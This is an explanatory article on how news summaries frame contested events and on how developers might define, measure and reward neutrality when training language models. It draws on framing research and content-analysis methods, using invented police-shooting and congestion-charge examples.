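# Training Models to Summarize Contested News Neutrally: Defining, Measuring and Rewarding Neutral Framing

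## What framing is and why a summary cannot avoid it

Framing means promoting one interpretation of an event through what a text includes, stresses and leaves out, and through its wording. Communication researchers have studied it in newspapers and television for about fifty years. It now concerns AI developers too, because many people get news summaries from language models. A developer who wants those summaries to be neutral has to define neutrality, find a way to measure it, and build that measurement into training. All three steps require understanding how an accurate sentence can favor a side.

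Take an invented case. On a Friday night a police officer stops a stolen car and shoots the driver, a man with two children, who dies. The police say he had a gun. His family say he was holding a phone. It is the city's fourth fatal police shooting of the year. Here are two summaries:

- A police officer shot and killed a father of two during a traffic stop on Friday, the city's fourth fatal police shooting this year.
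- A man who police say was armed died in an officer-involved shooting on Friday after police stopped a stolen car.

Both sentences would pass a fact-check, but they leave quite different impressions, partly because they select different facts. Only the first mentions the children and the yearly count, only the second mentions the gun and the stolen car, and neither mentions the family's denial. Order and wording also contribute. The first begins with the officer and uses "shot and killed", while the second begins with an armed man and uses "died". The last difference is grammatical. The officer is the subject of the verb in the first sentence, whereas the man is the subject in the second, which doesn't mention anyone firing a gun.

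Most later work on framing starts from the definition in *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which describes framing as choosing "some aspects of a perceived reality" and giving them more salience in a text, to promote a particular definition of a problem, an account of its cause, a moral evaluation or a recommended treatment. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news, in which civil wars were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the moral judgment, and American support for the other side was the remedy.

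The two police summaries also differ on these four functions. The problem in the first is police shootings, because the yearly count makes the death one of a series, while the problem in the second is an armed man in a stolen car. The cause is the officer's act in the first and, by implication, the man's conduct in the second. Neither summary states a moral judgment, but "father of two" draws attention to the family's loss, while "armed" makes the shooting look more like self-defense. The remedy is the least explicit of the four functions. Four deaths in a year suggest that a policy should change, whereas the second summary suggests no change. Under Entman's definition, a frame need not perform all four functions, and a single sentence can perform several.

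Entman defined salience as how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to an audience. Writers can make a fact more salient by placing it early, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. What they leave out matters as much. Entman observed that American news coverage of the debate before the 1991 Gulf War offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war probably later. The coverage hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so few people could come to favor it.

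Researchers usually trace the idea of framing to the sociologist Erving Goffman, whose *Frame Analysis* (1974) treated frames as shared cultural schemes that people use to make sense of everyday life. Entman later defined framing by features of the text itself, which a reader can point to and a developer can train a model on.

He also saw that reporters can follow every rule of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame, because scattering a few opposing facts through a story does not challenge the frame that organizes it. Adding "his family disputes this" to the end of the second police summary would make it fairer, but the story would still be about whether a man had a gun.

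### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

Researchers use the word "framing" for two different things. One is equivalence framing, which presents logically identical information in different words. In the classic example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), students imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programs to fight it. One group of 152 read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under program C, while program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C, although it has the same outcome as A, in which 200 of the 600 people live and 400 die.

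Emphasis framing steers interpretation by stressing some facts or considerations over others, so the two versions contain different information. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the contrast with equivalence framing using messages about smoking. Telling smokers that they will live longer if they quit is equivalent to telling them that they will die sooner if they carry on. A warning about the smoker's own health and a warning about second-hand smoke in the family are both true, but they give the smoker different information.

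Researchers disagree about whether the second kind should be called framing. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar, in *The End of Framing as We Know It* (2016), complained that the term had come to overlap with persuasion, agenda-setting and several other concepts, and they wanted to limit it to differences between logically equivalent wordings. Their worry is reasonable for a psychologist who wants to isolate the effect of wording, since an experiment that also changes the facts cannot do so. But for news, this limit would exclude most of the subject. Kunjar and colleagues reply that strictly equivalent wordings cover too little of what journalists do. This objection is even stronger for summaries, because two people who each reduce an article to a sentence will almost never keep the same facts. Hardly any of the differences between the two police summaries would count as framing under the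 narrower definition.

### How much frames move readers

The best-known evidence on political news comes from the political scientist Shanto Iyengar. In his television experiments on poverty, some viewers watched a story about a particular person or family in economic trouble, which he called an episodic frame. Others watched a story built on general evidence that showed no individual poor people, which he called a thematic frame. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar (1996) concluded that episodic coverage leads viewers to attribute problems such as poverty and terrorism to private individuals more than to government.

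Ostfeld and Mutz (2014), in *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News*, point out that Iyengar drew his material from real broadcasts, so the two versions differed in much besides the presence of a person. They also note that his findings varied a good deal from one comparison to the next. They ran their own experiment on immigration policy with a national sample of White Americans, keeping the stories otherwise identical. An identified victim increased support for policies that would help such victims only if the victim closely resembled the reader, and a dissimilar victim reduced it. A phrase like "father of two" may therefore affect readers differently, which is a problem for scoring phrases as favorable or unfavorable without considering who reads them.

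There is better-controlled evidence on how identifying the person who acted affects readers. In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) gave 2,402 adults in the United States one of four versions of a short news story about the same police killing. In one version, a police officer killed a 52-year-old man. In another, the man "was killed by a police officer". The other two did not say who killed him, only that he "was killed" or "died" in "an officer-involved shooting". Not identifying the officer as the killer cut the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points. Using the passive voice while still identifying the officer made no significant difference. At least for this kind of story, editors would therefore do better to look for sentences that omit the killer than for passive verbs.

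In a second arm of the experiment, some readers also learned that the man "was reportedly armed", and that clause lowered judgments of responsibility by 9 points as well. Including this clause is much harder to object to, because whether the man was armed bears on whether the officer did wrong, and a reader who changes their mind after learning it is reasoning properly. A summary can shift opinion by manipulating readers or by informing them, and we can't tell which from the size of the shift.

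Readers also tend to repeat the wording they read. When Moreno-Medina and colleagues asked participants to retell the story a few minutes later, 73 percent of those who had read the active version used the active voice. Among those who had read that the man "died", the figure was 35 percentage points lower.

It is less certain how far this holds outside experiments. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behavior, and small effects when people saw competing frames. Effects in the field can be weaker still. According to *The Impact of Media Framing in Complex Information Environments* (2025), when the German tabloid *Bild* increased its emphasis on crime in immigration coverage by 42 percent, surveys that followed the same people over time showed no effect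 on their attitudes to immigration.

So a single framed summary probably has little effect on a person who reads widely. Someone who asks a chatbot what happened and reads nothing else is closer to the laboratory condition, in which participants saw one frame and no competing one, though this is an inference from the studies' design that none of them tested. The case for neutral summaries also does not rest only on persuasion, since a reader can reasonably want a fair account of a dispute even if an unfair one would not have changed their mind.

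### Frame, slant and error

Error, slant and framing are three faults that are easy to confuse. An error is a statement that is false or that the source article does not support. Slant is how much a text favors one political side. A frame is the interpretation that a text promotes, and it can be present without error or slant.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives an example from a BBC story about meat. The human-written summary reported that, according to a study, sellers in South Africa had passed off donkey, water buffalo and goat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary said the country had been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Pastorino and Moosavi judge both compatible with the facts. The second is framed, since "scandal" evaluates the event and "growing" presents it as escalating. But the frame has no obvious slant, because it is hard to see which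 political party gains from it. If the model had written "horse" instead of "donkey", that would have been a factual error with little or no framing.

Pastorino and Moosavi note that the usual tests of summaries check factual accuracy, coherence and coverage of the source. A summary can do well on all of them and still favor one side in its framing.

A frame also does not need a partisan author. Moreno-Medina and colleagues found that American television news obscured the killer's role in 35.6 percent of stories about police killings, compared with 28.8 percent of stories about civilian homicides with an identified suspect. Station ownership and political leaning did not explain the gap. Stories tended to be more evasive when the police department's own statement was evasive, so reporters had probably carried over the department's language. A model that summarizes such a story can repeat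 that language even if neither the reporter nor the model is politically biased.

### Why compression forces a choice

Suppose an article contains twenty facts and a summary has room for three. There are 1,140 ways to choose the three facts and six ways to order each set, which makes 6,840 possible summaries before any choice of wording. Some are plainly bad, such as those that include trivial details, but a disputed story leaves many defensible summaries that emphasize different things, and the article does not determine which is right. Choosing one at random would not avoid framing, because a random summary also includes some facts and omits the rest.

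A longer summary reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ten sentences on the police shooting could include the gun, the phone, the children and the yearly count, but the summarizer would still have to choose which fact to put first and which verb to use for the shooting. The article being summarized also reflects someone's choice of what to include.

A summary with no emphasis is therefore impossible, so asking a model for one doesn't tell it what to write. Pastorino and Moosavi sort summaries into "Framed" and "Not Framed", where "Not Framed" means that a summary conveys the core event without adding an interpretive lens. Such a summary still involves selection. The donkey-meat sentence qualifies as "Not Framed", yet its writer chose to name three animals and attribute the finding to a study. A writer can avoid loaded wording, meaning words that carry a judgment one side of the dispute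 rejects, and can avoid selecting facts in a way that serves only one side. Existing definitions of neutrality conflict on how much more it requires.

### How a preference gets into a model

Developers have two main ways to push a model toward one kind of summary. The simpler is fine-tuning on reference summaries, which people have written or approved as examples of the desired output. The developer starts with a model that already writes fluently and gives it many articles paired with their references. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make each reference a more probable response to its article, so the model picks up the habits of the people who wrote the examples.

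Fine-tuning does seem to affect framing. In Pastorino and Moosavi's comparison of 27 systems, all now old, models fine-tuned on BBC summaries framed less often than their base versions. But by the same measure, about 53 percent of the human-written BBC summaries of political news had a frame, so a model that imitated them perfectly would frame about half of its political summaries too.

The other way is reinforcement learning, which needs no example summary to copy. The model writes several summaries of an article, each summary gets a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring summaries more likely. In chess the reward can simply be for a win, but for a news summary someone has to write a rubric, a set of criteria that a person or a model uses to score an output. A rubric for the police story might award points for making clear who fired and for attributing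 the claim about the gun to the police. Training can involve many thousands of summaries, too many for people to score by hand, so developers often use a grader, a second language model that scores each summary against the rubric.

Reinforcement learning increases whatever the reward measures, which may be much less than the developer intended. If a grader's rubric covers only factual errors and insulting language, both police summaries get full marks, and training on that reward would not push the model toward either one.

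## Choosing a definition of a neutral summary

The neutrality target is the written definition of a neutral summary that a developer trains a model to meet. Most proposals define neutrality as one of five things: fidelity to the source's own perspective, removal of any interpretive lens, balance between opposing sides, coverage in proportion to the evidence, or acceptance by readers on both sides.

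These targets can require very different summaries of the same text. Suppose a city began charging people in January to drive into its center. A newspaper columnist calls the charge "a cruel tax on working people" and says it is emptying the center. She quotes a baker who has lost a third of her trade, describes night-shift cleaners who have to drive because no bus runs, and demands that the council scrap the charge. She doesn't mention other local reports that traffic has fallen by 15 percent, that daytime buses are faster, and that card payments in the center's shops have held steady.

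| Target | What the developer compares the summary with | A summary that meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The column's perspective | The congestion charge is a cruel tax on working people that is emptying the city center, and the council must scrap it. |
| Removal | A plain account of the column's facts | The city introduced a congestion charge in January. A baker in the center says she has lost a third of her trade. |
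| Balance | The positions of the opposed sides | Opponents say the charge hurts low-paid drivers and shops. Supporters say it has cut traffic and made buses faster. |
| Proportion | The available evidence | A columnist says the charge is emptying the city center, but card payments there have held steady. Traffic is down 15 percent. |
| Acceptance | Ratings from readers on each side | Daytime buses are faster since the charge began, but some night workers with no bus now pay to reach their jobs. Residents disagree about whether that is fair. |

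The acceptance summary is a guess, because a developer would have to survey readers to find out whether they accept it. The summaries still differ a lot. A reader who saw only the fidelity summary would think the charge had failed, and one who saw only the removal summary wouldn't learn that anyone wanted to scrap it.

### Fidelity to the source

The case for fidelity is that a person who asks for a summary of a column usually wants to know what the columnist thinks. In *P^3SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether summarizers preserve an article's political leaning. They ran 500 news articles through six systems and used a classifier to label each article and each summary as left, center or right. The summary's label differed from the article's in more than half of the cases.

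They then built a summarizer guided by the same kind of label. It starts with random noise the length of a whole summary and refines it over 1,000 steps. At each step, the classifier labels the draft and the system adjusts the draft toward the article's label. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, 55 percent of the summaries had the same label as their article, compared with 49 percent for the best rival system.

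The classifier probably exaggerates how often summaries change an article's politics. It has only three labels, and they reflect American news. When Liu and colleagues applied it to BBC articles and their human-written summaries, 38 percent of the summaries appeared to have moved all the way from left to right, and only 5 percent from right to left. BBC writers are unlikely to have done that, and the classifier more likely misjudges single sentences or British ones.

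The problem persisted after the 2023 models. According to *Stance Drift* (2026), language models still often fail to preserve the position they are meant to convey, and changing the prompt only partly helps. When a cautious argument for a proposal conceded a few objections, some models mistook it for an argument against the proposal.

A left, center or right label also can't show whether a summary kept the force of an argument. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) looks at morally charged words instead. In one of its examples, an article quotes campaign groups harshly condemning an American climate plan. A summary saying that the groups "criticized" the plan would be accurate but would lose most of the condemnation.

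Liscio and colleagues trained a small model to find morally charged words in news articles, using 400 articles in which people had marked such words. They then told a larger model to keep those words when it summarized. Eight media experts rated how well the summaries preserved the moral framing on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.8 with an ordinary prompt to 4.0. Crowd workers' ratings rose much less, from 3.15 to 3.40. Their ratings didn't correlate with the number of charged words a summary kept, so a reward that counted those words would be a poor substitute for human judgment.

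A faithful summary of a slanted column is also slanted. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify a source's bias, and suggest showing readers a neutralized summary next to the faithful one. Attribution is a simpler remedy. "A columnist calls the charge a cruel tax and wants the council to scrap it" keeps the argument and makes clear whose it is. But the reader still gets only one side and doesn't find out about the card payments.

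### Removal of the lens

The removal target matches Pastorino and Moosavi's "Not Framed" label, which a judge assigns by reading only the summary. Training data can be these labels or pairs of sentences from before and after an editor removed a judgment. Wikipedia's edit history contains many such pairs.

Biased language is hard to remove, at least by prompting. *Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025) describes prompting a model to rewrite biased news paragraphs while keeping the facts. With the best prompt, the model removed all the biased language from 44.8 percent of the extremely biased paragraphs.

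Models sometimes remove emotional language without anyone asking for it. Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, trained two small open models this way and found that the sentiment of the models' summaries then varied 30 to 40 percent less. For example, a plain statement of fact might replace a phrase like "deeply concerning". A developer's model may therefore already flatten tone, and rewarding flat tone would push its summaries further from what the sources wrote.

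A flat tone doesn't guarantee the absence of a frame, either, as "officer-involved shooting" shows.

The removal summary of the column has a worse problem. It misreports what the columnist wrote by leaving out her argument, yet it keeps her choice of facts. It mentions only one effect of the charge, the baker's loss, so a reader will probably still conclude that the charge is bad for shops. Deleting the opinions from a one-sided text leaves a one-sided selection of facts and removes the strong language that would have warned the reader.

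### Balance between sides

Balance requires several articles on the same event. The developer labels each article's political leaning and checks how the summary treats each side. Some datasets also include a summary to imitate. For example, *NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022) pairs left, center and right reports with expert-written roundups.

"Balanced" can mean that the sides get equal shares of the summary, or that they get the same shares as in the source articles. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) measure both in *When Bigger Isn't Better*. They test for equal shares by labeling each sentence of a summary as left, center or right and taking the gap between the largest and smallest shares. They test for matching shares by comparing the political mix of the summary with that of the articles. Suppose six articles oppose the congestion charge and two support it. A summary split evenly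 between the sides would score well on the first test but badly on the second, and a summary that gave opponents three quarters of the space would do the opposite.

*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) points out that matching shares can also mislead when sources repeat each other. If all six hostile articles rely on the same baker, one sentence covers what they have in common, and giving them three quarters of the summary would mean repeating it. The paper instead proposes measuring how well the summary covers the content of each group's documents.

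Some systems write a separate summary for each side instead of dividing a single paragraph between them. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes one that writes an "agree" summary, a "disagree" summary and a merged one. Separate summaries can keep each side's argument intact, but a reader in a hurry may read only one.

All of these methods depend on someone sorting the sources into sides. Huang and colleagues use ratings of publishers, so an article gets its outlet's label regardless of its content. A local argument about driving also may not divide along party lines. Balance also doesn't show which side is right. The balanced summary of the congestion charge reports that opponents think the charge hurts shops, but leaves out the payment records that bear on the claim. When the evidence strongly favors one side, this becomes false balance, which presents the positions as equally supported.

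### Proportion to the evidence

Under the proportion target, the developer compares the summary with what reliable sources have established. The best-known version is Wikipedia's rule of due weight, which gives each position space in proportion to its support in those sources. This target needs the most data from outside the article, because somebody has to gather the evidence on every disputed claim and decide which sources count. A grader that is given only the column can't do this, because the column doesn't mention card payments.

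Evidence also can't settle every question. Card payments can show whether shoppers have stayed away, but not whether faster buses justify charging a night cleaner to get to work. In the first hours after an event, the only evidence may be an official statement, which comes with its own framing. Choosing sources can also be political. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, suspect that most disputes about facts are about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. If so, a proportion target turns much of the argument into one about which sources to approve.

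Written definitions often mix proportion with other targets. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of the political neutrality of two online encyclopedias, gave its graders a definition with eight conditions. Some concern proportion, such as not exaggerating fringe views, and others concern removal, such as avoiding judgmental language. A list like this becomes a problem when two conditions conflict. For example, "The columnist's main claim is wrong" might follow from the evidence but lacks an even tone.

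The same audit's researchers deleted the definition from the prompt and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, and 86 percent of the ratings stayed exactly the same. The graders may already have been applying a similar definition, or they may have made little use of the one in the prompt. Developers who plan to train with a grader should therefore check that its scores change when they change the definition.

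### Acceptance by both sides

Stray and colleagues define neutrality by how people react. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the average approval that an answer gets from two opposed groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. They discard any answer if some other answer gets more approval from one group and at least as much from the other. From the rest, they pick the answer with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂| and call it the point of maximum equal approval. If they didn't discard answers first, they could end up picking a refusal that both groups rated at 0.3, because its gap is zero even though it is no use to anyone.

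In a test of the idea, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers to questions about 20 disputed policies, such as gun control and school vouchers. An answer that argued for one side scored about 0.75 with that side and less than 0.5 with the other. An answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs averaged 0.68 with the more conservative side and 0.69 with the more liberal one. For every policy, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both groups. People who disagree about a policy can therefore often agree on a good answer, although nobody in the study rated a news summary.

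The main weakness is that readers' approval doesn't show that a summary is accurate. Suppose opponents of the congestion charge dislike the sentence about card payments more than supporters like it. Cutting the sentence would make the ratings more equal but the summary less informative. Stray and colleagues recognize this problem and deliberately chose disputes about values. They expect readers to give low ratings to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers toward accuracy, but they leave testing this to future work.

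A low rating may also reflect the reader's views more than the text. Psychologists have repeatedly found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent when the balanced answer replaced one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to readers who object to any mention of the other side.

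Somebody also has to decide which groups get a vote. Stray and colleagues suggest that a position should count if enough people hold it. If there is room for four positions, any like-minded group making up a quarter of the population would be represented. A false belief could qualify under this rule, whereas a proportion target would give it little space. The data are also expensive to collect, because each side needs its own panel of readers.

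### One article or a whole event

The right target depends partly on what the user asked for. If someone pastes in the column and asks for a summary, outside information is a fault. The card-payment figure is true, but a standard check of the summary against its source would mark it as an error because the column doesn't contain it. Balance and proportion are therefore hard to apply to a single article, unless the summarizer can add a clearly separate note. Fidelity with attribution fits this task best. The summary should say that the text is an opinion column, report what it argues, and not repeat its judgments as fact.

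If the user asks what is happening with the congestion charge, the summarizer has no single author to be faithful to. The column is one source among several, and the summarizer can draw on records that the columnist ignored. Proportion suits the factual question of whether trade has fallen, and balance the question of whether the charge is fair. Fidelity still matters, though less, because opponents should be able to recognize their own argument in the summary.

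A chatbot can easily confuse the two tasks. If a user asks about the charge, the chatbot might search the web, open the column and summarize it faithfully. The result could be an excellent summary of the column but would be a badly slanted answer to the question.

### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Some critics would object that none of these targets is really neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the idea of neutrality already favors certain values, such as tolerance and civility. They also argue that there is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are a political position too, and that staying silent tends to help whichever side is stronger. In their view, an observer cannot confirm that an action was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and nobody can fully know the intentions behind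 it. They add that the data and people that shape a model are biased, and that a model could be neutral on average and still sometimes give a biased answer.

The press critic Jay Rosen has long made a related complaint about journalists who say readers should trust them because they have no view, often by placing themselves midway between two camps. He calls this "the view from nowhere", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and would rather journalists told readers what their perspective is.

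These arguments do rule out a single neutral point. A summary halfway between the columnist's view and the council's still expresses a position, and each of the five targets depends on a choice that somebody could reject. Developers therefore shouldn't advertise a summarizer as having no standpoint, and they should publish the target they chose so that people can dispute it.

Political philosophers have also shown that different kinds of neutrality conflict. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites John Rawls's argument that neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect can't all hold at once. A summarizer could apply the same rules to every article and be designed to favor no one, yet still help the council by reporting the card payments. Neutrality of effect is the one to give up because, as Stray and colleagues point out, a machine that never changed anyone's political views would have to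 hide the facts most likely to change them.

One summary can still be more neutral than another. For example, a summary could say "The council's cruel tax is emptying the city center" or "A columnist calls the charge a cruel tax that is emptying the city center." The second version keeps the column's argument, so it does just as well on fidelity. It does better on removal and proportion, because the summarizer no longer asserts the judgment or the doubtful claim. It's no worse on balance, and supporters of the charge would probably find it easier to accept. A developer therefore has good reason to choose it whichever of the five targets they prefer. The ranking of other pairs depends on the target, as with the balance and proportion summaries in the table, and then the developer has to pick one target. But reinforcement learning needs only a ranking of the summaries a model produces, so none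 of them has to be perfectly neutral.

Fisher and colleagues accept this. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it. A model can refuse to answer, avoid the question, present all reasonable views, or label the bias in its answer. A developer can build a system that treats all users and topics alike, build one that mirrors each user's politics, or document the system's leanings. Society can also rely on many systems with different biases.

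Not all of these help with summaries. Refusal and avoidance are useless to someone who wants to know what an article argues. A system that mirrored each reader's politics would give opponents and supporters of the charge different accounts of the same event. Presenting all reasonable views is a form of balance, and it raises the same dispute about which views are reasonable.

Equal treatment is more promising, because a developer can test it without first locating a neutral point. The developer could write a second column that praises the congestion charge as "a triumph for working people", with equally selective evidence, and ask the model to summarize both. If the model states "triumph" as fact but attributes "cruel" to the columnist, its summaries favor the charge's supporters.

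## Measuring frames in news text

A person can compare summaries of two congestion-charge columns by eye, but comparing thousands of summaries takes a procedure that gives the same answer when different people apply it to the same text. Communication researchers use content analysis, in which trained readers, called coders, label texts according to written rules. *What's in a Frame?*, Matthes's review of 131 framing studies from fifteen journals, found imprecise definitions and too little reporting of whether coders agreed.

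### The steps of a content analysis

Kunjar and colleagues' study of news about the 2022 mpox outbreak is a good example of the procedure. They collected 3,314 articles from 131 outlets and kept the 2,224 that were mainly about the outbreak.

Measuring frames requires choosing a unit, the stretch of text that gets a label. One option is to label the whole article and mark a frame as present if it appears at least once. Most framing studies use the article as the unit, probably because it is easy to define, according to *The Content Analysis of Media Frames* (Matthes and Kohring, 2008). The drawback is that an article with one sentence about racial inequality gets the same label as an article devoted to it. In a two-sentence summary, the clause is a better unit because a few words, such as "who police say was armed", can change how readers interpret the event.

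Researchers also have to choose where the frames come from. In deductive coding, they start with a list of frames from earlier work and check which ones occur. Other teams can easily repeat this and compare topics, but it misses any frame that isn't on the list. In inductive coding, researchers develop the frames from a sample of the text, which fits the topic better but takes longer and is harder to repeat. Kunjar and colleagues worked inductively because public health had no standard list. Two of them read 100 articles and identified seven frames, including "public health failure", which covers bureaucratic obstacles, scarce resources and incompetent institutions.

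They then wrote a codebook, the instructions coders follow when labeling. It described each frame using Entman's four functions (problem, cause, moral judgment and remedy) and listed when not to apply the label. Coders had to look for explicit statements and ignore connotations. That rule makes it easier for coders to agree, but it would work poorly for summaries, where much of the framing is in the connotations.

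Before the main coding begins, coders practice on the same texts separately and compare results. In the first round, the two mpox coders gave the same label 86 percent of the time. Much of that agreement could have come from chance, because the average frame appeared in only 20 percent of the articles. A coder who answered "absent" every time would have been right 80 percent of the time. Researchers therefore prefer a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.57 in the first round and rose to 0.84 after the coders discussed their disagreements and coded again. Kunjar and colleagues treat anything above 0.6 as reasonably reliable.

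High agreement doesn't prove the labels are right, since two people who talk for long enough may settle on a reading that nobody else would share. Matthes and Kohring warn that researchers can find their own frames instead of the media's, and that coders with a fixed list tend to force articles into it. A developer can test for this by giving the codebook to someone who took no part in the discussions.

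Once agreement is high enough, the coders label the remaining texts, or a model does it for them.

### Four ways to record a frame

The simplest way to measure frames is with a list of questions. *Framing European Politics* (Semetko and Valkenburg, 2000) used 20 yes-or-no questions to detect five frames in Dutch news: conflict, human interest, economic consequences, morality and responsibility. One of the human-interest questions is "Does the story provide a human example or 'human face' on the issue?" For the police shooting, the answer is yes for the summary with "father of two" and no for the summary with "officer-involved shooting". A story's score for a frame is the share of that frame's questions answered yes. Semetko and Valkenburg dropped two questions, including one about winners and losers, because the answers did not correlate with answers to the other questions for the same frame.

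The four coders agreed at least 92 percent of the time on every question. But this is raw agreement, which isn't corrected for chance, and some frames were very rare. The average morality score was 0.02, so a coder who always answered no to the morality questions would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

These questions detect frames, not slant. One conflict question is whether the story mentions two or more sides of the issue. The balanced summary of the congestion charge would get a yes because it includes both opponents and supporters, while the removal summary would get a no because it mentions only the baker. Training a model to lower its frame scores would therefore push it toward less balanced summaries.

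Asking about each frame separately prevents some false assumptions. A coder who knows Iyengar's findings might assume that an episodic story, about one person or event, blames individuals. Semetko and Valkenburg classed 92 percent of Dutch television stories as episodic, yet the two serious news programs often presented the government as responsible. A coder therefore can't infer who a story blames from whether it is about one person or event. Semetko and Valkenburg didn't study viewers, so their result doesn't refute Iyengar's experiments.

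*The Policy Frames Codebook* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2020) defines 15 broader dimensions that apply across policy issues, including economics, morality and fairness. Narrower frames fall under these dimensions. For example, the "innocence" frame, the risk of executing an innocent person, comes up in debates about the death penalty but not about smoking bans. The codebook places it under fairness, which can also apply to smoking. Researchers can train and test automatic coders on the Media Frames Corpus, a collection of news articles that people labeled with these dimensions.

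A label such as "economic" identifies the kind of consideration but not which side it helps. It would apply to both "a baker has lost a third of her trade" and "card payments have held steady". A summary could therefore match its source on every dimension and still report only the evidence against the charge.

Matthes and Kohring infer frames from smaller elements of an article instead of asking coders to identify frames directly. Their coders read 1,000 *New York Times* articles on biotechnology and recorded elements such as the topic, the main actor, and whether the article credited science, business or politics with the benefits. A program then grouped articles with similar answers, repeatedly merging the most similar groups and measuring how mixed they became. For 1992 to 1996, going from four groups to three raised this measure by 105 points, but going from three to two raised it by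 210, so Matthes and Kohring stopped at three. In the largest group, business was the main actor in 92 percent of articles and got credit for the benefits in 75 percent. They named this frame "Economic Prospect".

Because the coders don't know which frame they are coding, their expectations influence the results less. New frames can also emerge, as one about genetically modified food did after 1997. But the method still takes judgment. For 1997 to 2001 the team settled on six groups, although the stopping point wasn't clear: merging down to five raised the measure by 69 points, and merging down to four raised it by another 72. The largest of the six groups contained no attributions of responsibility and few moral judgments, so it may be more a topic than a frame. Clustering also needs hundreds of texts, so it can't score a single summary. The individual coding questions can still be applied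 to one summary, and asking whom it credits or blames is useful even without clustering.

The most detailed of the four instruments is the oldest. In 1993 the communication researchers Zhongdang Pan and Gerald Kosicki proposed going through a story one proposition at a time and recording four kinds of structure. Here is how they might apply to the "officer-involved" summary:

- Syntax is the arrangement of the text. The claim that the man was armed comes first.
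- Script is the sequence of events and who took part. A man dies, but nobody fires.
- Theme is how the text connects its facts. The stolen car supplies a reason for the stop and makes the man look dangerous.
- Rhetoric is the choice of words and images. "Officer-involved" is vague about what the officer did.

This is the only one of the four instruments that routinely records order. Matthes and Kohring consider it too complex for large samples and say it is unclear how the recorded features together make up a frame. Complexity is less of a problem for summaries, because a two-sentence summary contains only a few propositions.

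### Biased wording and biased information

Computer scientists have mostly tried to detect bias, which they can mark in a particular phrase. Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013) studied changes that Wikipedia editors had made to remove bias, and separated one-sided wording from wording that affects whether a claim seems true. They call one-sided wording "framing bias", a much narrower use of "framing" than Entman's. An invented example is "The city introduced a draconian driving charge." An invented example of the second kind is "The columnist pointed out that the charge is emptying the center", where "pointed out" presupposes that the columnist is right. "Claimed" would hint that she is wrong, and "said" would do neither.

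The BASIL dataset, which Fan and colleagues released in 2019, separates lexical bias from informational bias. "The columnist ranted about the charge" has lexical bias, because "ranted" carries a judgment. "The columnist, who owns three cars, criticized the charge" has informational bias. Its wording is plain and the detail about the cars may be true, but that detail encourages readers to dismiss her argument as self-interest. Fan and colleagues found more informational than lexical bias in 300 news articles. Both Wikipedia categories concern wording, so a detector built only for them would miss the sentence about the three cars.

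Highlighting phrases also can't capture omissions. If a summary omits the family's statement that the man was holding a phone, an annotator has no phrase to highlight. BASIL's articles come in sets of three on the same event, one from each of three outlets, so annotators can compare them.

### What word lists and sentiment scores miss

Counting words takes little work and gives the same result every time, but it tends to measure topics rather than frames. Matthes and Kohring describe a study of the 1996 Republican primaries in which a program grouped words that often appeared together. The researchers called one group, "charity", "charities", "charitable" and "money", the charity frame. Those words show that candidates and reporters discussed charity, but not what they said about it.

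Kunjar and colleagues tested word-counting classifiers on two tasks. For identifying whether an article was mainly about mpox, the classifier's kappa was 0.90, higher than that of any large language model they tried. This makes sense, because an article that mentions "monkeypox" five times is probably about mpox. For detecting frames, the same kind of classifier had a kappa of 0.28.

Word counts also ignore order. Consider two sentences about the police shooting:

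- Police say he had a gun, but his family say he was holding a phone.
- His family say he was holding a phone, but police say he had a gun.

Both sentences contain the same fifteen words, so any method that only counts words must give them the same score, even though each ends with a different side's claim. A word list would also miss omissions. If the first sentence were shortened to "Police say he had a gun", it would leave out the other side but still contain no loaded wording.

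Sentiment scores, which rate how positive or negative a text is, can reflect the events reported rather than how they are framed. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (Hoxha and Qirici, 2026) used a language model to label the sentiment of Albanian news articles, then measured each outlet's "framing bias" on a topic as its share of positive articles minus its share of negative ones. An outlet that accurately reports a string of corruption convictions would look hostile by this measure. Both police summaries would probably score negative because both report a death.

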